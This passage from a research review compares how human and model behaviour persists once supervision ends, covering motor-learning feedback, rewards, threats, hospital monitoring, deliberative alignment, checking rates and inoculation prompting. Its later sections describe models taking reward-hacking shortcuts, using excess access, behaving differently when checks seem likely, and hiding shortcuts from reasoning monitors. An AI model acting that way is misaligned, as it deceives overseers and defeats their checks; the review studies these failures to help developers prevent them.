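Qu and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning may not repair the damage. In their account, a model trained long enough to fit human solutions closely memorises them, and its attempts at a problem become very similar. On a hard problem, those attempts will usually all fail in much the same way, so GRPO has no successful attempt to reinforce.

Stopping the fine-tuning early creates the opposite problem. The model's attempts become too random because it has lost some of its own way of reasoning but hasn't yet learned the human one. Researchers measure this randomness with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours a few.

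They also tried a milder form of imitation. They took the opening of each human solution, added a continuation written by the model that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The table compares single-try success rates on their hard training problems and the 2025 AIME.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% |
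| Imitating human openings with the model's own continuations | 5.1% | 38.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from the original model | 13.6% | 49.6% |

Using the model's own continuations reduced the harm but didn't remove it. After Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way, reinforcement learning made almost no more hard problems solvable than it did when applied to the original model. The fine-tuned model's entropy stayed low throughout reinforcement learning. Training on too few solutions can narrow what a model tries next, even when the model wrote most of each solution itself.

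Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, avoids this because it never trains the model to reproduce the human-written opening. They also tried LUFFY with their human-written solutions but couldn't get it to train stably.

### When demonstrations do help

Qu and colleagues accept that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning often works when good expert reasoning is available, and they suggest that some problems may require it. If a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem, giving it the opening of a solution in the prompt may not be enough, and it may have to learn from the solution directly.

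In Wu and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning on solutions the model had written with restricted tokens, followed by further reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone. The restriction kept those solutions much closer to the model's usual writing than a human solution would be, although that may not explain the whole gain.

LUFFY's mixed results suggest that the benefit of demonstrations also depends on the model's earlier training. Of the three models, Llama had the least earlier training in maths and Qwen3 the most, including extensive reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5, which was in between, was the only one that gained. Llama may have been too weak to use DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while Qwen3 already had reasoning habits that imitation could disrupt. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because there were just three models and they also differ in size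 and design.

The successful methods also let the learner practise on its own attempts, either during imitation, as in kickstarting, or soon after it, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A developer can check whether a fine-tuned model is ready for this by having it attempt each training problem several times. If the model has a mix of successes and failures on fewer problems than the original model did, GRPO will have less signal to train it on, even if its average score has gone up.

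## What people do when supervision ends

Unlike hints and demonstrations, supervision often concerns things that people can already do but may not bother to do. A nurse who stops washing their hands after an inspector leaves still knows how to wash them. To predict whether a behaviour will last after supervision ends, researchers need to know why the person was doing it.

Psychologists have studied what happens when people lose feedback, rewards or the threat of punishment. Of the three, feedback is most like a hint, because without it a person may not know whether they are doing the task correctly.

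### Feedback after every attempt

In the mid-twentieth century, researchers who studied movement skills thought more feedback was better. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, quotes a 1961 review that found "no improvement without KR" (knowledge of results, or information about how close an attempt came to its goal). Researchers reached this view mostly by measuring people during practice, while they were still getting feedback.

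Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter challenged it in 1984 with the guidance hypothesis. In their view, feedback guides people so effectively that they come to rely on it and don't learn to notice their own errors. Someone who gets feedback after every attempt should therefore do better during practice but worse on a later test without it.

Two experiments from 1978 and 1981 had suggested this. People learned a simple positioning movement and got feedback ten times, either after every attempt or after only some of them. Those who got it after one attempt in ten were the least accurate during practice but the most accurate on a later day, when nobody got feedback. They had also made ten times as many attempts as the people who got feedback every time, so the extra practice could explain the result.

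In Schmidt and Shapiro's *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (1988), students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to finish in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group made 102 attempts with feedback after each, and another made the same number with feedback after every third. The second group made larger errors during practice. Two days later, without feedback, it was slightly more accurate than the first, but the difference was not significant.

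Their next experiment gave a clearer result. In it, 72 students made 140 attempts at a similar movement. Some students saw a graph of their times after every attempt, and others saw one only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, the average error was 22 milliseconds for students who saw the graph after every attempt and 52 for those who saw it after every 15. Ten minutes after practice, the groups did about equally well without feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro report that after two days the order had reversed, and the students who had seen the graph least often were about twice as accurate as those who had seen it every time. One sentence in their report gives the two groups' figures the other way round, but the surrounding text and the conclusions describe a reversal.

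Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, used such results to criticize a general tendency among trainers to assume that whatever speeds up improvement during practice will also help people later, when they work alone or face a slightly different task. Researchers in this field now usually wait at least 24 hours before testing, because memories of a movement keep changing after practice, partly during sleep. That delay has no direct counterpart in a language model, whose weights stay the same between tests unless somebody trains it again.

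### Why the guidance hypothesis is in doubt

Many later experiments, including work published by Winstein and Schmidt in 1990, also found that people learned more with less feedback, but the combined evidence is much less convincing. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) pooled 75 comparisons with 2,228 participants and found that reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, immediately afterwards or after a delay. It also found no evidence that the effect changed over time, although such a change is the central prediction of the guidance hypothesis.

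*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covers much of the same research, using 37 studies with enough data to analyse. People given less feedback did better by an average of 0.21 standard deviations after a delay and 0.06 immediately. If the true advantage were the same at both times, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time.

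These analyses don't prove that the amount of feedback makes no difference. An experiment would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.21. The 37 studies averaged 31 people each, counting all groups. Experiments this small will miss most real effects of that size, and those that find a significant effect will usually exaggerate it.

McKay's own experiment tested fading directly. The 72 participants putted golf balls from behind a screen that hid where the ball stopped. Half heard the result of all 50 putts, while the others heard the result of half their putts, with more feedback at the start than at the end. The next day, the two groups did not differ significantly at either the practised distance or a longer one.

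The best amount of feedback may also depend on the task. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complex movement for two days with feedback on all, half or none of their attempts. On the third day, without feedback, the group that had received it on every attempt showed more of the intended technique than the group that had received none, and the half-feedback group was in between. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised a balance task with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts, and only the 67% group improved.

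A meta-analysis by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) confirmed the reversal only under particular conditions, including certain laboratory tasks and a lot of practice. But leaving out some feedback generally did no harm, so trainers don't have to give it after every attempt. This conclusion fits most of the evidence above.

### Rewards that come only sometimes

Schmidt and Shapiro noticed that their results resembled older findings in animals. An animal rewarded every time it presses a lever stops pressing soon after the rewards end, while one rewarded only some of the time keeps pressing for longer. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where extinction means the decline of a behaviour after its reward stops.

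One explanation, according to *Affective–associative two-process theory*, is that the animal responds to the number of expected rewards it has missed. Suppose it gives up after missing five. It would then stop after five unrewarded presses if every press used to earn a reward, but after about 20 if only one in four did.

Another explanation is that occasional rewards make the end of rewards harder to notice. With a one-in-four chance of a reward on each press, ten presses in a row will go unrewarded about 6% of the time even while the rewards continue. With constant rewards, a single unrewarded press is a clear sign that something has changed. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a simulation in which a simple reinforcement learning program behaved the same way. The program used the time since its last reward to work out which situation it was in.

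The experiments in the same paper concerned fear, which animals learn when a signal comes before something unpleasant. When the researchers phased out the unpleasant event gradually, the fear was less likely to return. They argue that an animal treats a sudden change as a new situation and keeps what it learned in the old one, while a gradual change alters the original learning. If the same applies to behaviour that people want to keep, fading out a reward slowly could delay the decline but make the behaviour harder to revive.

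Researchers have found the effect in many species, but *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that most tests have used animals. In several experiments with people, participants learned to blink at a signal that came before a puff of air to the eye. According to *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning*, those who got the puff after only some of the signals kept blinking at the signal for longer once the puffs stopped than those who had got it every time. In some of the experiments, they had also taken longer to learn to blink at the signal.

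Slot machines are the popular example because gamblers keep playing through long losing streaks, but *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites researchers who call the evidence on gambling sparse. Frequent gamblers do take longer than recreational ones to stop responding after rewards end, but frequent gambling could be the cause or the result of that persistence.

Occasional reward therefore seems to make behaviour last longer, at least for simple responses. The behaviour still declines, only more slowly, so its persistence does not show that anyone has come to value it for its own sake.

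### Whether rewards reduce interest

Rewards could also do lasting harm by replacing a person's own reasons for doing something. In a typical experiment, some people get a reward for an enjoyable activity, such as solving puzzles, and others do it without one. The researchers then stop the rewards, leave everyone free to do as they like, and record how long each person continues the activity.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, combined 128 studies. The table gives the average effects, in standard deviations, on what people chose to do afterwards.

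| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on later free choice |
|---|---:|
| Take part in the activity | −0.40 |
| Complete it | −0.36 |
| Do it well | −0.28 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means that the average person who got a reward spent less free time on the activity than about 66% of those who got none. Rewards had a smaller effect on how interesting people said the activity was, at −0.15 for rewards given for taking part and −0.17 for those given for completing it. Positive feedback, such as praise, increased later interest.

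A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found that the harm rewards do to intrinsic motivation is limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan argued in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001) that this analysis was seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied with a new analysis in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* and called the belief in widespread harm a myth.

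The two sides disagree mainly about how far the basic result applies. Cameron and colleagues accept that interest can fall when people already enjoy a task and expect a material reward that depends little on how well they perform. They found no such harm when the task was dull. They also found none when the reward depended closely on performance, but Deci and colleagues did.

This dispute matters for applying the research because much of what supervisors reward is dull. Paying a child to draw could reduce an interest the child already had. Someone paid to fill in a safety checklist has much less interest to lose, but the payment could still replace their belief that the checklist matters.

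### Mild and severe threats

In 1963, Aronson and Carlsmith tested whether the severity of a threat affects how children feel about a forbidden activity. Each child rated some toys, and the experimenter then forbade one that the child liked, threatening either mild or severe punishment. According to Lumen Learning, none of the children played with the forbidden toy while the experimenter was away. Afterwards, the children threatened with mild punishment liked the toy less than before, and less than those threatened with severe punishment did.

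Aronson and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A severe threat is an obvious reason to avoid a favourite toy, but a mild one barely explains the child's restraint, so the child resolves the conflict by deciding that the toy isn't so good. In Lumen Learning's alternative explanation, children are unsure how much they like the toy and judge this partly from their own behaviour.

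Freedman tested how long the effect lasted in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). Children who had resisted a very desirable toy got another chance to play with it several weeks later, without the threat. Those who had received the mild threat were more likely to leave the toy alone. This is unusually direct evidence about persistence, because these children had all behaved the same way under supervision and differed only in the threat they had received.

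The experiments are also about 60 years old, and a much larger recent test has weakened the theory behind them. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) repeated a 1983 experiment in laboratories in many countries. Participants wrote an essay in favour of something they opposed. Some were encouraged to feel they had a free choice, and others were simply told to write it. The people given a choice did not change their minds more than the others. Dissonance theory predicts that they would, because they couldn't blame the instruction for what they wrote.

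That experiment didn't involve toys or threats, so it doesn't refute Freedman's result. But FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* describes choice as central to the theory, and choice is also the usual explanation for the mild threat's effect. Until somebody repeats the toy experiment on a large scale, Freedman's result is only weak support for using the mildest threat that works.

### Hand-washing after electronic monitoring

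A much larger study comes from hospitals, where staff know they should clean their hands but often don't. Staats, Dai, Hofmann and Milkman (2017) studied a system of electronic badges that recorded whether each person cleaned their hands. They followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

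The 71 hospital units in the study started monitoring at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from general trends. Compliance rose sharply once monitoring began, especially in units where compliance was already relatively high. Staff without badges did not change their habits, so a general hygiene campaign is less likely to have caused the rise.

The improvement faded even while the badges were in use. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that compliance peaked after 20 months and was back to its first-month level after three years. The researchers calculated that, at that rate, compliance would take ten years to return to its level before monitoring. They concluded that managers had to keep acting on the results rather than "monitor and forget".

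In the nine units that stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. Similarly, the students in Turkey who lost their AI tutor did worse than students who had never had one.

In *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* (Becker's Hospital Review), Dai suggests that fear of punishment had replaced the staff's own motivation, so they had neither once monitoring ended. Dai adds that the researchers could not test this explanation because they had no data on what the staff were thinking.

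Other explanations are possible. The researchers did not choose at random which units would stop monitoring, so a unit whose managers had lost interest in hand hygiene might have dropped the system and also paid less attention to hand-washing in other ways. Staff might also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that hand-washing no longer mattered to the hospital. The study gives good evidence that monitoring can improve behaviour for a while, but weaker evidence that it leaves people less willing to behave well without it.

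### Different reasons for following a rule

Self-determination theory, which Deci and Ryan developed, is an account of what might separate behaviour that lasts from behaviour that doesn't. It describes internalisation as a matter of degree. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, a paper about a classical Chinese text for children, sets out three forms of what the theory calls regulation. Applied to a nurse who cleans their hands, they look like this:

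| Form of regulation | Why the nurse does it | What should happen without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| External | To avoid a reprimand | The nurse stops |
| Introjected | To avoid feeling guilty or ashamed | The nurse continues while the guilt lasts |
| Identified | Because it protects patients | The nurse continues |

A supervisor would see the same behaviour in all three cases. The theory also predicts that pressure can move a person up this table, from acting on a reason they accept to acting out of fear, which is awkward for anyone who relies on surveillance. Dai's account of the hospitals is an example.

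The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska drew a similar distinction between two kinds of obedience in young children. In committed compliance, the child wholeheartedly embraces the parent's rule. In situational compliance, the child cooperates but needs the parent to keep enforcing it.

Researchers can distinguish committed from situational compliance while the parent is still in the room. In *Maternal Psychological Problems During Pregnancy and Child Externalizing Problems*, parents told three-year-olds not to touch a set of attractive toys. Observers rated the child's behaviour in 20-second segments over four minutes. They recorded committed compliance if the child made no attempt to touch the toys and needed no reminders, and situational compliance if the child needed regular prompting or had difficulty complying. The rating therefore uses the amount of enforcement a child needs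 now to estimate how the child will behave without it.

Kochanska's research has linked committed compliance, but not situational compliance, to whether children follow the rule when alone. This is a correlation, so a calm temperament or a good relationship with the parent could explain both. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* also warns that willing obedience can be hard for observers to distinguish from obedience to avoid punishment.

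Following a rule without supervision also takes self-control. Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013), in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, studied 82 German children. Mothers of the children who were better at stopping themselves in a computer task also reported that their children followed rules more willingly. A child may accept a rule and still break it for lack of self-control, so a lapse after supervision ends doesn't always mean that the child obeyed only out of fear.

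Self-determination theory also suggests that giving people choices should strengthen their motivation. Some researchers have applied this to skills and argued that even a trivial choice improves learning. McKay tested the claim by letting some people choose the colour of their golf balls or darts and giving others colours that someone else had chosen. Choice brought no benefit in the golf experiment. In the dart experiment, with 128 participants, the people without a choice threw more accurately, but the groups did not differ significantly when throwing at a new target.

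McKay also combined 56 experiments on choice during practice. The average benefit was 0.43 standard deviations, but it came almost entirely from published studies. After a correction for the tendency to publish only significant results, the estimate fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant. A literature full of positive results can therefore greatly overstate an effect. These experiments measured skill rather than obedience, so choice may still help get people to accept a rule.

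### How strong the evidence is

None of the experiments on threats or monitoring compared a gradual end to supervision with a sudden one, so they can't show how fast to withdraw it. They do suggest several things that might help behaviour last:

| What might help behaviour last | Strength of evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent feedback during practice | Weak | No reliable benefit across many small studies |
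| Rewarding the behaviour only some of the time | Strong in animals, moderate in people | It slows the decline but doesn't prevent it |
| Not offering material rewards for what people already enjoy | Moderate | Many experiments, with disagreement about how far the result applies |
| Using the mildest threat that works | Weak | Old experiments, and a related test failed |
| Getting people to accept the reason for a rule | Weak to moderate | Mostly correlations, and motives are hard to observe |
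| Continuing to act on what monitoring finds | Weak | A recommendation from one large study that did not test it |

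## Reducing oversight of a model's conduct

Developers can reduce oversight by taking the rules out of a model's prompt, by checking fewer of its attempts, or by removing signs that a check is likely. Without the rules in its prompt, a model may not know what they require. If developers check less often, the rules stay the same, but breaking them may earn more reward. Removing the signs changes neither the rules nor the rewards, and it tests whether the model follows the rules only when a check seems likely.

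### Teaching the rules and then deleting them

Deliberative alignment trains a model to apply written safety rules that are no longer in its prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it on its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
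2. They put the relevant safety rules in its prompt with a user's request, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A grading model that also has the rules scores the results, and developers keep the good ones.
4. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.
5. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the grading model still has the rules.

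Steps 2 to 4 are a form of context distillation, as *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) notes. Because the reasoning discusses the rules, the model learns the rules themselves as well as the right answers. In earlier methods, only the grader had the rules, so the model had to infer them from examples.

Liu and colleagues treated it as a fault when a model cited a guide that was no longer in its prompt. In deliberative alignment, developers want the model to cite rules that are not in its prompt, and it can do so accurately because it was trained on them. Developers still have to test whether the model recalls the rules correctly, and they may have to retrain it when the rules change.

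OpenAI reports that o1, which was trained with deliberative alignment, resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused fewer harmless ones. It also did well on kinds of safety problem that its training hadn't covered. But these models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. It also doesn't show what happens when checking ends, because the grader enforced the rules throughout reinforcement learning.

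### Testing a trained model with a shorter prompt

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do computer tasks using no more access than each task needs, a principle called least privilege. For example, a model asked to read a bug report and suggest a fix may read the file but not change it. They then tested the same trained model with and without its rules.

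A program checked every action before and after it ran. It scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of access: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. For each kind, the program calculated:

excess = max(0, highest level used − level the task needs)

The model lost reward for excess access and for attempting actions that the program blocked. Blocking an action prevented the damage, while training still discouraged the attempt.

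Tu and Tu trained the model with a long prompt that described the environment and included a reminder to use as little access as possible. They then shortened the prompt and gave the model eight attempts at each of 206 tasks. They counted an attempt as a safe success if the model completed the task, gathered the necessary evidence and used no excess access.

| Prompt | Untrained model, safe success | Trained model, safe success | Trained model, excess access |
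|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 61.65% | 97.63% | 0.73% |
| No least-privilege reminders | 60.92% | 97.63% | 0.97% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% | 1.46% |

The trained model's safe success barely changed, but its excess access doubled, from about 12 of 1,648 attempts to 24. These numbers are small, but they matter more than the overall score to a developer worried about rare, serious mistakes. The one-line prompt also left out useful information about the tools, which may explain part of the untrained model's decline.

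The table shows the best of three training runs. The other two reached only about 86% safe success with the full prompt, and Tu and Tu chose the best run using the same 206 tasks. They didn't report whether the two weaker models could also do without the rules.

The training helped much less on an unfamiliar benchmark, where a model can finish each task with a low-access tool but may switch to a more powerful one after a temporary failure. Without a reminder about access, the trained model used too much access in 45.0% of cases and the untrained model in 45.2%. With a reminder, the rates fell to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained model.

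Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on this benchmark. The model's rate of excess access fell to 38.1% without the reminder and 26.7% with it. The reminder made a bigger difference than before, so training had not replaced it. Developers have some evidence for removing rules when a model's work closely resembles its training, but should keep them for unfamiliar work.

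### How often developers need to check

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, because the model sometimes fails, while an unchecked shortcut always earns 1. If the developer checks a random share q of attempts and gives a reward of c to any shortcut found, the average reward for a shortcut is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × c

Checking deters the shortcut if this average is lower than the average reward for honest work, h. Rearranging gives the minimum rate:

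q > (1 − h) / (1 − c)

If a shortcut earns 0 when checked, the developer has to check more than 40% of attempts. If it earns −1, any rate above 20% is enough. The required rate also depends on how well the model does when it works honestly:

| Average reward for honest work | Rate needed if a caught shortcut earns 0 | Rate needed if it earns −1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% |
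| 0.8 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% |

Developers can therefore check less often as the model improves, which is a form of adaptive fading. But a rate that suits the average task may be too low for hard ones. With 40% checking and a reward of 0 for caught shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.6 on average, even on a task where honest work earns only 0.2. The model could learn to work honestly on easy tasks and take shortcuts on hard ones, so developers should check hard tasks more often.

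Checks can also miss shortcuts. If a check catches a shortcut with probability d, the developer has to divide the required rate by d. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a classifier to approve or block a coding agent's actions. Tu and Tu cite a test by Anthropic in which the classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions and an outside test in which it missed as many as 81%.

If a training check missed 17% of shortcuts, the required checking rates in the main example would rise from 40% and 20% to about 48% and 24%. If it missed 81%, both would exceed 100%, so even checking every attempt would not deter the shortcut. Anthropic's classifier screens actions while people use the agent, not during training, so its error rates only illustrate how much a training check's quality could matter.

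Random checking also makes training less consistent. If the developer checks 10% of attempts, 43% of GRPO groups of eight contain no checked attempt, and in those groups training favours shortcuts over honest attempts that earn less. If the developer checks 40%, fewer than 2% of groups contain no checked attempt. A harsher penalty allows less frequent checking, but learning then depends on fewer checked attempts.

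Ending the checks doesn't itself change a model's weights, but if training continues without them, the shortcut again gets more reward than honest work. A model that still takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts will do so at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, which gives training something to reinforce. Before ending the checks, developers should therefore make sure the shortcut is very rare, as well as less rewarded than honest work.

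### When some misconduct gets through

There is little direct experimental evidence on how often developers need to check a model's conduct. A useful experiment would train copies of one model, check each at a different rate, and compare their behaviour after the checks stopped.

Experiments that mix good and bad training examples offer some indirect evidence about reducing oversight, because incomplete checking also lets some misconduct into training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful answers and insecure code that users hadn't asked for. Training on such code alone can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct also behaves badly in unrelated situations.

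Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. The rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in a code format similar to the training examples. It was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Some misalignment remained in this format when only 5% of the training examples were bad.

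In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a general question about making money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

These models imitated fixed examples and received no penalties, so the results don't show what checking rate would work in reinforcement learning. They do suggest that misconduct missed in one type of task can persist in similar tasks while average test scores look good. Developers should therefore include every type of task in their random checks.

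### Removing the signs of a check

The calculation of checking rates assumes that checked and unchecked attempts look alike to the model. This matters because models can act differently when they believe they are unobserved.

Suppose a developer checks 40% of attempts, twice the minimum rate, and gives a reward of −1 for each shortcut it catches. A certain style of wording appears in 80% of the checked attempts but only 20% of the unchecked ones. The chance of a check is 73% when the wording is present and 14% when it is absent. Without the wording, a shortcut earns 0.71 on average, more than the 0.6 for honest work. If the model learns the difference, training will favour shortcuts in the 56% of attempts that lack the wording.

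Developers can avoid this problem in training by choosing at random which attempts to check after the model has finished them, so that the prompt contains no information about the choice. Tests before release are harder to disguise, because an artificial situation may look different from ordinary use. Deliberative alignment doesn't solve this, because a model can know the rules and still apply them only in situations that resemble tests.

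*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach and labels training examples by how strong the evaluation is. The model is meant to learn how behaviour should differ between weak and strong oversight, and then to behave well under stronger oversight than it had in training. The paper describes its two experiments as small proofs of concept. If the method works, the model could come to depend on the label, so developers would need to test it without the label.

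### Asking for unwanted behaviour in training

When developers know that their training data or rewards encourage bad behaviour but can't easily correct them, they can use inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training and remove it afterwards, so that less of the behaviour persists.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. The training prompts included an instruction to write this kind of code. When later prompted without the instruction, the model wrote more correct programs, and fewer that passed only the visible test, than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction.

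Wichers and colleagues tried four instructions, and with two of them the model wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training solution was bad. They suggest that the examples still taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

They also reduced a model's agreement with wrong answers in maths, its reliance on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, and harassment in online replies. The wording could matter. In the maths experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

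In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The method could therefore suppress one habit while keeping another from the same examples.

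Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code with an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broader bad behaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed.

### Why the instruction can stop a habit from forming

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so the model's general behaviour has less need to change. Suppose a model would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. For a choice with probability p, supervised fine-tuning initially pushes towards that choice in proportion to:

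1 − p

The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. The real calculation covers every token, but the example shows how an instruction can reduce what the model learns from the same answer.

Two results from Tan and colleagues support this explanation. An instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour didn't prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate invented characters with particular habits. An instruction that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

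Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure it. But the instructions also worked on a model that, before training, showed none of the behaviour even when given them, so drawing out the behaviour can't be the whole explanation for why they work.

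Developers may also struggle to find a suitable instruction for harmful behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts failed to elicit the behaviour they described, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. If so, the method may be least reliable for the behaviours developers most want to prevent.

### How the unwanted behaviour can return

Inoculation can make a behaviour rare in ordinary use without removing it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five sets of harmful advice, using the same instruction to be malicious each time. Without an instruction, the trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average. Restoring the training instruction raised the rate to 48.1%.

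Other prompts can have a similar effect, including some with the opposite meaning. Kwon and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal states predicted which prompts would have this effect more accurately than similarity between the texts. On emergent misalignment, the rank correlation was 0.89 for internal states and 0.67 for text. Developers could compare internal states to choose prompts for testing, although the correlation doesn't prove that similar internal states cause the behaviour to return.

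Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour was less likely to return if the model had trained on its own answers or on examples with written reasoning, but neither change eliminated the problem. The finding about a model's own answers matters for reinforcement learning, where models usually train on their own attempts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and cites evidence that inoculation gives only partial protection against shortcuts in reinforcement learning.

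Developers can add examples of good behaviour that omit the inoculation instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that even a small set of such examples reduced unwanted behaviour and helped preserve useful habits. A direct request could still bring the unwanted behaviour back.

Africa and Holmes tried to make the instruction unavailable to users. They taught a frozen model a new token that stood for the unwanted behaviour, used the token as the inoculation prompt, and removed it before release. In one experiment with dangerous sports advice, an ordinary English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after standard inoculation with added good examples, but 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the new token.

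Africa and Holmes's method worked less well for some other behaviours, and it failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' wrong answers. In two of the three models, someone with access to the weights could still recover part of the dangerous advice. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that an invented token did not fully contain the unwanted behaviour. After further fine-tuning, prompts without the token could still produce that behaviour. Replacing the token with English synonyms sometimes gave the same result, although this varied widely between training runs.

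Developers can instead store the unwanted learning in separate weights and delete those weights before release. In Africa and Holmes's main experiments, this left less unwanted behaviour than their token did, but two of the three models also kept less of the useful behaviour. Developers may therefore have to give up some useful behaviour to remove more of the unwanted behaviour.

### Inoculation and the mild-threat experiments

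Inoculation resembles the severe threat in the toy experiments more than the mild one. A severe threat is enough to explain why a child avoids the toy. An inoculation instruction similarly explains the model's bad answer, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves without the instruction. In both cases, the strong outside explanation should make the behaviour less likely to last, which is useful for a developer trying to prevent bad answers but not for a parent who wants the child to keep avoiding the toy.

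If the analogy holds, keeping an instruction to behave well in the prompt throughout training could limit how much good behaviour remains without it. Deliberative alignment avoids this by deleting the rules from the prompt before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' earlier results are consistent with this, because their models did better without a skill in the prompt if the researchers had removed it during training.

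Tu and Tu's results are less clear. They kept their reminders in the prompt throughout training, but the trained model still behaved well on familiar tasks without them. Reinforcement learning may have taught the behaviour strongly enough to overcome any dependence on the reminders. On the unfamiliar benchmark, the trained model did no better than the untrained one unless it had a reminder, but the difference between the tasks could explain that.

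The theory behind the toy experiments depends on discomfort, a sense of choice and changes in what the child likes, whereas inoculation is explained by a change in how probable the training answer is alone. Models also respond to details of wording and format that have no clear counterpart in the threat experiments. The children's results can suggest what to test on models, but they don't provide evidence that inoculation will work.

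### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Developers can also weaken their oversight by penalising the evidence they use to detect misconduct. If a model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut, penalising that reasoning can make the model less likely to take the shortcut, to mention it, or both. A monitor that reads the reasoning may then find fewer problems even though the model's conduct hasn't improved.

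Google found this pattern after accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---:|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
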